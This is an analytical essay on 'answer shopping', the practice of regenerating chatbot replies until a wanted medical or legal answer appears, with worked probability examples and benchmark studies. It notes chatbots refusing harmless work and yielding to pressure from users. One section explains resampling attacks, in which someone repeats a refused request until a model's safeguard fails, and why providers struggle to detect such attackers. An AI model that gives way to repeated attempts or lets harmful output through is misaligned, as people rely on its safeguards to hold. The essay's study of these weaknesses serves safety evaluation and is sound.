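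Models of the same generation also differ in consistency. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each graded the same samples from a Thai bar exam three times at a temperature of zero. On a measure of self-agreement where 1 is perfect, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) also found marked differences among three models given the same prompts at the same temperature. The model whose plans stayed closest in meaning still changed its wording from run to run.

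How much a model's answers vary can also depend on the service that runs it. The medical device researchers sent identical requests to 14 deployments, each a combination of a model and a service. On 49 prompts, three deployments returned exactly the same text every time within a day, while some changed their output on 48 or all 49. Most of those changes were probably to explanations and quotations. Still, a user who regenerates answers to get a preferred one may see more variation in one product than in another that advertises the same model.

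### When regenerating is enough

A shopper doesn't need an unstable model. They need one welcome answer, and they can keep trying. If *q* is the chance that a single reply reaches the conclusion they want, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance on each try | Within 5 tries | Within 10 tries | Within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
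| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

A model with a stability of 90% is mostly dependable for someone who asks once, but someone who wants the other answer and is willing to regenerate ten times will probably get it. The "near-unanimous" cases in the VALUEPRISM study include some with one dissenting answer in ten, and a determined patient would have a reasonable chance of getting that answer. Even ten identical answers don't rule out a different one on a later try, because a model with a 10% chance of dissenting each time would produce such a run about a third of the time. The 200 uniform answers from GPT-5 in the accident case are much stronger evidence of stability. A model that departed from the expected answer just 2% of the time would produce a run that long less than once in 50 attempts.

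Regenerating is most likely to produce the answer a user wants when the question is close, when the model is older or smaller, or when the user has asked for open-ended advice and would be happy with any of several replies. For example, a tenant whose lease could reasonably mean two things may need to regenerate only a few times, but if the lease plainly says that he owes the rent, he will probably have to change the question.

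Some answers that users want are also rare because of how developers train their models. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, where they gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointment. When antibiotics came up, the chatbot recommended them without reservations 7.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for diagnostic tests. The researchers attribute the difference to developers' fear of legal liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary scan probably wouldn't.

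A patient who wants a scan would hardly need to regenerate the answer. One who wants antibiotics would have a harder time. The 7.8% figure doesn't give the odds for a single patient, though, because it is an average over people with different complaints, some of whom may have needed the drugs. For someone with an ordinary cold, the chance on each try could be so close to zero that no realistic number of tries would help.

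When a model keeps giving the same answer, the VALUEPRISM results suggest that gentle rephrasing is also unlikely to change it. A user shopping for an answer would do better to add or remove facts, or to argue over several messages. They could also try another chatbot. On the split appeals, any two of the three models disagreed about the winner in 21% to 30% of their verdicts. Chandak and colleagues found that their 12 models differed in the priority they gave to values such as a patient's autonomy, with no sign that the models varied less than the physicians did. A patient who gets the same unwelcome recommendation ten times from one chatbot may therefore get the opposite from another.

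### Stable answers can still be wrong

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) shows that a repeated answer can be a very unreliable sign that a model knows what it is talking about, though people may reasonably take it as one. The study tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer. Its questions included 200 from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question appeared in five styles, including the original wording, a formal version, a plain version, and one that told the model to answer as a physician. The models ran at temperature zero and had to pick one of the listed options.

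Google's Gemma 2, the smallest of the five models, was also the most consistent. It gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of the 200 questions, but that answer was wrong on 77 of them, or 38.5% of the full set. When all five answers agreed, they were right at most 39% of the time. The model's accuracy across all 200 questions was 40%, so agreement was essentially no help in predicting whether an answer was correct.

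Meta's Llama 3.2 was less consistent but more often right. It gave the same answer in all five styles on only 35% of the questions, but its most common answer was correct on 49%. Hariprasad imagines a doctor whose tool suggests a blood clot in the lung however she phrases the question. She takes the repetition as a sign of confidence, but the patient has pneumonia.

These models are tiny by current standards and did poorly on an exam that the best models handle easily. A stronger model should make fewer errors, but it can still repeat the ones it makes. In every run of the accident case, GPT-4.1 applied the law of the state where both parties lived. That was the expected answer under the loose standard and the wrong one under the firm rule, so it was right 100% of the time in one half of the experiment and 0% in the other. Regenerating would never have exposed the mistake. With the plainest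 wording of the question, three of the models in the insurance study gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios, whatever the policy covered.

Consistency can also mean that many users get the same doubtful judgement. In the preventive care survey, Avnat and colleagues looked at advice on diet, exercise and weight during short visits, which doctors often leave out despite its high expected benefit. About 38% of the physicians said they would be likely to raise it, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians played by the models. A patient who asked one doctor after another would have met one who brought up exercise fairly soon, whereas the models mostly left it out each time they were run.

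## How far can an answer be trusted once it has been picked from several?

An answer that someone picked from several because they liked it is weaker evidence than the same answer would be if they had asked only once. If they rejected several warnings to get it, the full set of answers may even support the opposite conclusion.

If an answer has a 10% chance of appearing on each independent try, it has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten tries, because all ten miss it only 35% of the time. The general formula is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the chance on each try and *n* is the number of tries. It applies whether or not the answer is true, so a user who keeps regenerating will often get the answer they want even if it is false.

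The formula applies to one question at a time and can mislead when *q*, the chance on each try, is an average over many questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama 3 model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Calculating from each problem's own success rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a chatbot's average rate of changing its mind is a poor guide to whether it will ever do so on one patient's question.

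### A worked example

Suppose a woman who takes a drug every day asks a chatbot whether she can safely stop, and there is a 50% chance that she can. Suppose also that the chatbot gives the right answer nine times in ten on 80% of such questions, and the wrong answer nine times in ten on the other 20%, perhaps because it learned something false. She can't tell which kind of question hers is. These numbers are made up, but they make it easy to calculate the effect of regenerating until she gets the answer she wants.

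She asks once and the chatbot answers "safe". If stopping really is safe, the probability of that answer is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and if stopping is dangerous, it is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Since the chances were even to begin with, the chance that stopping is safe is now 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.26), or 74%.

Now suppose she is willing to ask up to ten times, and she sends a friend a screenshot of a "safe" answer. The friend knows only that "safe" appeared at least once in ten tries. If stopping is safe, that is almost certain on a question the chatbot usually gets right, and has a probability of 65% on one it usually gets wrong:

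0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.93

If stopping is dangerous, the two cases swap places:

0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.72

For the friend, the chance that stopping is safe is 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.72), or 56%, which is little better than a coin toss. When stopping is dangerous, being prepared to ask ten times instead of once also raises the chance of getting a false "safe" from 26% to a worrying 72%.

The woman knows more than her friend does. Say the chatbot answered "unsafe" three times before it answered "safe". If stopping is safe, the probability of that sequence is

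0.8 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0153

and if stopping is dangerous, it is

0.8 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0585

The chance that stopping is safe is therefore 0.0153 / (0.0153 + 0.0585), or 20.7%. The welcome fourth answer raised it only slightly, from 20.1%. If she disregards the three warnings, she will believe the chance is 74%.

The same calculation gives a different result for each try on which "safe" could first appear.

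| First "safe" answer | Chance that stopping is safe |
|---|---|
| 1st try | 74% |
| 2nd try | 50% |
| 3rd try | 26% |
| 4th try | 21% |
| 10th try | 20% |

On the second try, the two answers cancel out, and her estimate returns to what it was at the start. The friend's 56% is an average over all these possibilities, weighted by their likelihood.

The starting odds matter too. If nine in ten such drugs were safe to stop, a single "safe" answer would raise the chance that this one is safe to 96%. Three warnings followed by a "safe" would lower it to 70%, so danger would no longer be the more likely outcome.

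Someone who regenerates answers could object that chatbots warn people too readily. The friend described on Hacker News believed this when he blamed ChatGPT's safeguards for its advice. If he was right, the warnings he received deserved less weight. Suppose a chatbot warns 60% of the time when stopping is safe and 95% of the time when it is dangerous, its answers are independent, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Three warnings followed by a "safe" would then leave a 67% chance that stopping is safe, so the one "safe" would outweigh the three warnings. A user who ignored the warnings would put the chance at 89%. The objection also holds only if the chatbot rarely answers "safe" when stopping is dangerous, which someone who has merely grown tired of warnings can't know.

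In a parallel case from mathematics, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had models attempt problems repeatedly while an automatic checker accepted or rejected each solution. Human experts then reviewed a sample of the accepted solutions. Of those that took two attempts, 28% were wrong, rising to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two AI judges found far fewer errors, putting the last figure at 24% and 13%, so a second chatbot may miss errors in an answer that took many attempts to get.

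### Stopping early and throwing answers away

Statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem called optional stopping, in which a researcher tests the data repeatedly as they come in and stops collecting once the result is statistically significant. By convention, a single test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect, and every extra look at the data adds another chance. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) confirmed in simulations that more looks produce more false positives. In theory, a researcher with unlimited resources would always get a significant result eventually. The paper cites a survey in which 15.6% of researchers admitted to optional stopping.

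But a researcher who stops early still analyses all the data collected, whereas an answer shopper disregards unwelcome answers. Shopping is therefore closer to another practice in Stefan and Schönbrodt's catalogue, measuring several outcomes and reporting only a significant one. In their simulations, choosing from ten unrelated outcomes raised the false-positive rate from 5% to roughly 40%. The formula for the shopper's chances gives the same figure (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%).

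Stopping at a welcome answer does not mislead someone who counts every answer. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, using the Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another. A stopping rule multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so it cancels out. In the drug example, a woman who planned to ask exactly four times and got three warnings and then a "safe" should conclude that the chance is 21%. A woman who stopped after the same four answers because she liked the last one should reach the same figure, but the shopper makes the mistake of leaving out the three warnings.

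Counting every answer doesn't remove every problem with optional stopping. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* notes that only some of the tests Bayesians recommend control the rate of false positives when researchers stop at will. Likewise, even if the woman calculates her 21% correctly, a persistent user will still get a false "safe" 72% of the time when stopping is dangerous. A full record protects the people who see it, but her friend sees only a screenshot.

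### Why more answers soon stop helping

Someone who does count every answer can learn more from several than from one. A common method is majority voting, which AI researchers call self-consistency. A program draws several answers from a model and keeps the most frequent. The rationale, as Althoubi (2026) describes it in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, is that a model's answers will vary when it is uncertain, so agreement is a sign that the answer is right. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the method originally raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without extra training.

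In the drug example, the chatbot is right 74% of the time when asked once. The majority answer is right 78% of the time with three answers and 79% with five, but it can't exceed 80% however many answers are collected. On the other 20% of questions, the chatbot usually gives the wrong answer, so asking again usually repeats the mistake, and collecting more answers makes a wrong majority more likely.

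*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that for questions with two possible answers, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches, as responses are added, the share of questions on which the model is right more than half the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise proves that, on a single question, voting settles on the wrong answer if the model gives it more often than the right one.

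The limit also applies to unanimous answers. If the chatbot tells the woman "safe" ten times out of ten, the chance that stopping is safe rises only to 80%, from 74% after one answer. If the answers were independent and each was right 74% of the time, ten in agreement would put the odds that stopping is safe at more than 30,000 to one. The answers aren't independent because they come from the same model and share its errors.

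*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in a mathematics competition, uses a simple formula for how much repeated answers are worth. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two answers, *N* answers count for only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. The correlation in the drug example is about 0.53, which makes ten answers worth about 1.7. The obvious remedy is to have the model approach the problem in different ways, and the study tried this by giving each attempt its own strategy. It didn't work.

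Real models repeat their errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across 15 further samples. A user who regenerated such an answer 15 times would see no inconsistency to suggest it was wrong.

On hard questions, a model can often repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 39% of its high-agreement cases, or 28% when told to reason step by step. Agreement was associated with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly. GPT-4.1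 is now an old model, but in an exploratory check of three newer Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable one was also overconfident.

Current chatbots often reason at length before they answer. Althoubi tested how this affects errors by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and drawing eight answers to each problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On the graduate-level science questions, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. But reasoning also made errors rarer: averaged over the tests, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model is therefore less likely to get a wrong answer, but when the answer is wrong, regenerating it is less likely to reveal the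 error.

Similar evidence comes from medicine. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts with how prone they were to known medical mistakes. Among models with similar scores on medical knowledge, the more consistent ones made more of these mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the mistakes would occur, so a patient can't use consistency to tell where the model is likely to be wrong.

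Repeated answers seem to improve accuracy very little on legal documents. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had four models answer 30 questions and compared single answers with votes among three answers. When the three requests were identical, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. A vote can overrule an occasional correct answer as well as correct an occasional error.

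Asking other chatbots helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a user would have needed some way other than voting to recognise the correct answer.

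### Picking with a check and picking with a wish

Picking one answer out of many can work very well when the user has a good way to recognise a correct one. Programmers and AI developers widely use best-of-N selection, which means generating *N* answers and keeping the one that scores highest by some criterion. An answer shopper does something similar, but chooses the answer they want to hear.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how much the criterion for picking an answer matters. They had a model fix reported faults in real software, where automatic tests could check each attempt. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, increasing the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to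 98.4%. But the best available method of picking an answer, by majority vote or with a scoring model, picked a correct one for only 41.4% of problems, up from 40.5%.

Iyengar puts both parts of the process into one formula. Let *s* be the chance that a user accepts any given answer, and *a* the chance that an answer is both accepted and correct. After *N* tries, the chance of having picked a correct answer is

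(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Each new try raises the chance of finding at least one answer the user accepts, but it doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. With a perfect check, that share is 100%. If 30% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and the user's check accepts all of those and a tenth of the wrong ones, the share is 0.30 / 0.37, or 81%. On a harder question, where only 5% of the answers are correct, the share falls to 34% with the same check.

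Suppose a woman wants to stop taking her drug and regenerates the AI's response until it says that stopping is safe. With unlimited tries, she will always get that answer, whether or not it is true. If there was a 50% chance that stopping was safe before she asked, there is still a 50% chance after she gets the answer she wanted.

Checking whether an answer makes sense may be a poor way to choose between medical answers, though most users would say they do this rather than just take the one they like. In the GPT-3 experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people without medical training judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. If half of a chatbot's answers were correct and a user accepted them at those rates, 52% of the accepted answers would be correct. This calculation treats every low-accuracy answer as wrong, which is too harsh, but it shows how little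 a plausible-sounding explanation helps a layperson choose.

Better checks also have limits. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran much stricter tests on the programs that passed. As the models made more attempts, the share of passing programs that failed the stricter tests rose, steeply for some models and gradually for others. This happened because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving tasks on which a passing program was more likely to be faulty, not because later attempts were worse.

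They also calculated the best number of attempts when a faulty program does harm. If the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, that number was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if the attempts cost nothing. With greater harm, it could be zero. The same reasoning applies with more force to the woman's question, because wrongly stopping a necessary drug can do far more harm than taking it for another week until a pharmacist can answer.

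Stroebl and colleagues point out that proof checkers are an exception, because they never accept a false proof. A user can therefore let a model try a thousand times and trust the one proof that passes. Some everyday answers can be checked almost as reliably. A tenant might ask a chatbot ten times for a law that lets him leave an unheated flat, and look up each one in the official code. If nine don't exist or don't apply and the tenth plainly covers his case, the nine failures are no reason to doubt the tenth, because he has checked it against a source outside the model. The woman can't check her "safe" answer by rereading it, but she could check it with her doctor, her pharmacist or the drug's official leaflet.

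### When several answers are defensible

The worked example assumes that stopping the drug either is safe or isn't, but many legal questions have no settled answer until a court rules. If a lease is ambiguous, the landlord and the tenant may both have a reasonable case, and a lawyer would be expected to look for the best argument for the client. A tenant who regenerates answers until one favours him could argue that he is doing the same.

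Picking a preferred answer from several can be a sensible way to find arguments. In the test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, the legal expert found nothing unsound in the conflicting answers, so someone who keeps the favourable one may well have a respectable argument. He can also check an argument, unlike a prediction, by looking up the cases it relies on and seeing whether they support what the answer claims.

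Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared the answers with the courts' actual decisions. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.4%, so the answers predicted the outcome about as well as a coin toss. The models had only a five-paragraph summary that presented both sides with equal strength, while the judges had the full record, and newer models might do better. Still, on questions as close as these, a tenant learns almost nothing about who would win from either the unfavourable answer he discards or the favourable one he keeps, even if the one he keeps reads like a confident prediction.

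The answers a tenant discards are also useful because they probably contain the arguments his landlord's lawyer will make, which he will need to respond to. He can take the favourable answer to a lawyer, or use its argument in a letter to his landlord, without relying on it to predict the outcome of a dispute, but he is relying on it that way if he stops paying rent because of it.

Some medical decisions are similarly open. In the dilemmas used by Chandak and colleagues, the choice depended on values such as a patient's independence or the avoidance of harm. A patient who rejects nine recommendations for one option and keeps the single recommendation for the other hasn't necessarily chosen badly, because many doctors might support the rarer option. But regenerating is an inefficient way to find that option, since the models mostly repeated one recommendation even where physicians were sharply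 divided. Their answers often acknowledged values on both sides, so a patient may learn more about the alternative by reading one answer closely, or by asking for the best case for each option, than by asking the same question ten times.

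## What does answer shopping share with resampling attacks on safeguards?

Answer shopping and resampling attacks both involve resampling, which means drawing several answers from the same model for the same request. Attackers do this to get past a chatbot's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with things like weapons or fraud. After a refusal, they repeat the request until a harmful reply gets through.

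Answer shopping and resampling attacks both work because a system that usually responds well can still respond badly to someone who can try without limit. If a safeguard holds 99 times in 100 and the tries are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting past it within 100 attempts. A patient hoping for an answer that appears once in 100 responses has the same chance of getting it within 100 tries. In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported that safeguards on leading models often failed against many attempts, even where they usually withstood a single one.

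Testers can miss this weakness if they ask each question only a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four older or smaller models with about 90 prompts on risky subjects. With three tries per prompt, their average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 tries per prompt at temperature zero, Google's Gemma 3N gave harmful replies 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B 1.3%. The estimates settled after 20 to 50 tries, so testers can find failures this common without making as many tries as a persistent attacker might.

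Rare failures may appear only when millions of people use a system. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely individual queries were to produce an unwanted behaviour, and used the highest of these probabilities to forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. With millions of users, an answer that appears once in 10,000 tries will reach somebody even if everyone asks only once. An answer shopper or an attacker makes many tries alone and keeps the result they wanted.

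### How shoppers differ from attackers

An attacker wants material that the provider withholds from everyone, while a shopper usually wants a conclusion that is true for some people, such as that a mole is harmless or that a tenant owes no rent. A filter that blocked every reply calling a mole harmless would stop the shopper but also block many correct answers.

Attackers and answer shoppers also judge success differently. An attacker needs instructions that work and will find out whether they do by trying them. A shopper counts the preferred answer as a success even if it is false, and may not discover the mistake until, for example, a mole has grown or a landlord has sued.

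Attackers know they are trying to get past a safeguard, while shoppers may believe they are correcting a mistaken or overcautious reply. Often no safeguard is involved, as when a chatbot interprets a lease and answers that the tenant probably owes the rent.

Resampling attacks mostly harm other people, while answer shoppers mostly put themselves at risk. But shoppers can also put others at risk, such as a parent who regenerates advice about a child's fever, or a landlord who regenerates an answer until it says he can change a tenant's locks. An attack may also harm nobody if a security researcher runs it with the provider's permission.

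Answer shopping and resampling attacks can look similar to a provider. In both cases, it can see from its records that one account sent the same request many times and stopped after a particular reply. An attacker's record will probably contain refusals, while a shopper's may contain only ordinary answers, but the provider can't tell from either why the person stopped. Starting a new chat doesn't necessarily hide the pattern. The blogger Zvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that people had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Claude Fable 5, which could be long enough for the provider to compare a request with earlier ones.

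### A patient who wants a lower dose

Suppose a man takes tablets for high blood pressure and feels dizzy when he stands up. He asks a chatbot whether he can halve the dose. In its first six answers, it advises him to speak to his doctor before doing so, and he regenerates each one. The seventh answer explains how to cut down over two weeks, and he follows it.

Suppose a man who feels dizzy asks about changing the dose of his medication, and regenerates the answer until it no longer advises him to see a doctor. He is answer shopping, but it is harder to tell whether he has also evaded a safeguard. The advice could be a medical judgement, because dizziness has many causes and a doctor would want to measure his blood pressure. It could also be a precaution the developer trained the model to include whenever someone asks about changing a dose. The wording may be identical in both cases, so he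 can't tell which it is.

A user who regenerates a cautious answer because he thinks the company only wants to avoid a lawsuit knows he is getting around a safeguard, as an attacker does. He may be right that the chatbot is too cautious. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 64.8% of non-urgent cases that patients could have managed at home. But its advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, so he has no good reason to assume that it errs only on the side of caution.

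In other ways he is still a patient. He wants an answer that might be true, and he bears most of the risk, although others share it if he drives while unwell. If the provider blocked his account, he would still be dizzy and have the tablets.

There seem to be no figures on how often regenerating gets past advice like this, but researchers have measured what happens when patients argue. In *MedPRESS* (2026), a test of how models respond to pressure over several messages, models failed at least once in 82.1% of conversations in which patients demanded medication. Across the whole test, 20.3% of the answers were ambiguous. *MedPRESS* warns against treating these as safe, because a vague reply can leave patients feeling free to go ahead. The man with the tablets may also take a vague reply as permission.

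*SIM-UT* (2026) found a similar weakness in medical triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. Chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but were prone to withdraw their advice when simulated users played down the symptoms without adding new facts. The study counts a chatbot as unsafe if it resists one attempt but gives in to a later one. To be safe for an answer shopper, a system would also have to resist every attempt. But the simulated users argued with the chatbots instead of regenerating answers, so the results don't show how often regenerating would work.

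### Scoring the worst of several answers

An average score describes what a user can expect from one answer. An answer shopper can see many answers and may choose one of the worst, so a model with a good average may still be unsafe for them.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations released in May 2025, addressed this with a measure called worst-at-*k*. The tester collects several answers to each case and scores them all, then draws *k* of them at random and keeps only the lowest score. Averaged over *M* cases, the result is

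worst-at-*k* = (1/*M*) Σ_j min(scores of *k* answers to case *j*)

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers to a question about stopping a drug. Nine score 0.8 out of 1, and one, which tells the patient to stop immediately, scores 0.2. The average is 0.74. A random group of five answers includes the bad one half the time, so worst-at-5, the average lowest score across such groups, is 0.5. A group of ten always includes it, so worst-at-10 is 0.2.

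*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models, which are now old, had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, found larger drops for some models. They collected ten answers to each of 60 cases at a temperature of 1. When only the worst of the ten answers counted (worst-at-10), the score of the medical model MedGPT fell by about a third, and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet below 0.1. Most models' scores dropped less at a temperature of 0.2.

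These results warrant some caution. The lead author works for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT, which performed best. DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers, and it agreed only moderately with physicians (0.42, where 1 is perfect), though the physicians agreed with each other only slightly more (0.45). Grading errors matter more for worst-at-*k* than for an average, because one answer scored too low can determine the result for the whole case.

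A later study from the same company, *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on dentistry. It reports that worst-at-*k* fell as *k* rose for every model, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A fall was expected, since adding answers can never raise the minimum. The differences between tasks are more informative. Scores fell least on multiple-choice questions and most in long conversations with a simulated patient, which are closer to how people use a chatbot.

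Worst-at-*k* also doesn't measure exactly what a shopper would choose. An answer may score badly because it leaves out a follow-up plan, but nobody would regenerate to get rid of the plan. A shopper might even prefer the best answer, if the conclusion they want is true. A more direct test would be to pick a tempting but unsafe conclusion for each case, such as "you can stop the drug", and count how often it appears at least once in *k* answers.

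There appear to be no worst-at-*k* results for medical advice from the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence is from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on simple tasks such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks came in groups of four similar versions, and the strictest score required a model to get all four versions right on each of four tries.

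| Model | One try | Same task, all 4 tries | Four versions, all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Repeating the same task lowered the scores only slightly, so these models were fairly consistent when the question stayed the same. Most of the drop came from requiring success on every version, because small changes to the question's details exposed more failures. Most of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so the percentages are weak evidence about medical or legal advice.

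Models can be much less consistent at medical work. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) had models carry out 100 tasks in electronic health records, such as reviewing a patient's results and ordering treatment. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on one try but only 28% on all three tries. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed about 10% on all three, so some tasks must have been reliably easy for it and others hard.

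A narrower system can do better. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that follows clinical guidelines and gave the right level of urgency on all ten runs for 47 of 50 cases. A model that searched the web changed its answer at least once on 13 of the 50. Its mistakes tended to make cases seem more urgent than they were, which wouldn't help a shopper who wanted to be told they could stay at home.

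### Why it is hard to tell attackers from patients

A provider could respond to resampling attacks by flagging accounts that send the same request many times, but this would also flag many people who mean no harm. In the WildChat conversations, nearly one message in 20 repeated an earlier prompt. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) describes a Reddit user who blamed "nondeterminism" for the varying answers people get when they ask the same question several times.

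People with health anxiety or OCD may repeat a question because of their illness. Others may ask again because they didn't understand the reply. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2006 report in which 36% of adults had basic or below-basic health literacy, meaning they might struggle with ordinary medical information. It also cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. If a flag for repeated questions cut off access, some of them could lose the chatbot while making that decision.

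Attackers are probably so rare among people who repeat health questions that even a good flag for repetition would mostly catch harmless users. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. Suppose 1% of them repeat a question often enough to be flagged, and the flag also catches all 2,300 attackers using the service that week. Only about one flagged account in 1,000 would belong to an attacker, and the other 2.3 million would be harmless. Even if a second check correctly cleared 90% of the harmless accounts, 99% of those left would still be harmless. The 1% and the 2,300 are made up, but attackers would have to be far more common to change the conclusion.

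Attackers can also adapt more easily than ordinary users. An attacker who expects a limit on repeated requests can spread them over several accounts, but a frightened patient who doesn't know about the limit will keep using the same account.

Considering the subject of a request as well as the number of repeats should help tell answer shopping from attacks. Someone who asks 30 times about a mole is unlikely to be planning an attack. But safeguards based on subject matter also stop harmless users. Zvi wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Claude Fable 5 to hand over to a weaker model. R&D World reports that the same model hit a safety refusal on 20.9% of trials in Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, which used only harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time.

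Some requests look the same whoever sends them. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets may ask again and again how many are dangerous, and so may someone planning a poisoning. The parent is more likely to keep asking if the first reply is a refusal.

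## How far does the comparison with doctor shopping hold?

Answer shopping is much like one form of doctor shopping, going from doctor to doctor for a preferred diagnosis. It is less like collecting painkiller prescriptions from several doctors, which is the subject of most research on doctor shopping. Companies looking for a lenient auditor are a better-studied parallel, and a closer one because they also want a favourable judgement.

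### Who counts as a doctor shopper

Doctor shopping means seeing several doctors to get a prescription or diagnosis that one doctor would not give, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Kruse, Kindred and colleagues (2020), in *Health Information Technology and Doctor Shopping*, describe it in two different ways. In one, a patient visits several doctors "to attain a preferred medical diagnosis without distinct material gain". In the other, a patient gets at least six prescriptions from at least six prescribers within six months.

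Other studies use different thresholds. *Exploring Opioid Prescription Patterns and Overdose Rates in South Carolina (2017–2021)* required four prescribers and four pharmacies in a year. *Doctor-Shopping Behaviors among Traditional Chinese Medicine Users in Taiwan* (2015) counted anyone who consulted five or more practitioners of Chinese medicine in a year, regardless of their reasons. Nearly half of the patients who used Western medicine in Taiwan saw more than five doctors a year, so the same threshold would have classified them as doctor shoppers too.

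The number of doctors a patient sees reveals little about the patient's motives. *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids* (2021), from Quebec, lists convenience, price and an unavailable doctor or drug as innocent reasons to see several prescribers. It therefore counted only patients whose prescriptions from different doctors overlapped. *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* (2021) notes that people with cancer may legitimately need prescriptions from several doctors in a row.

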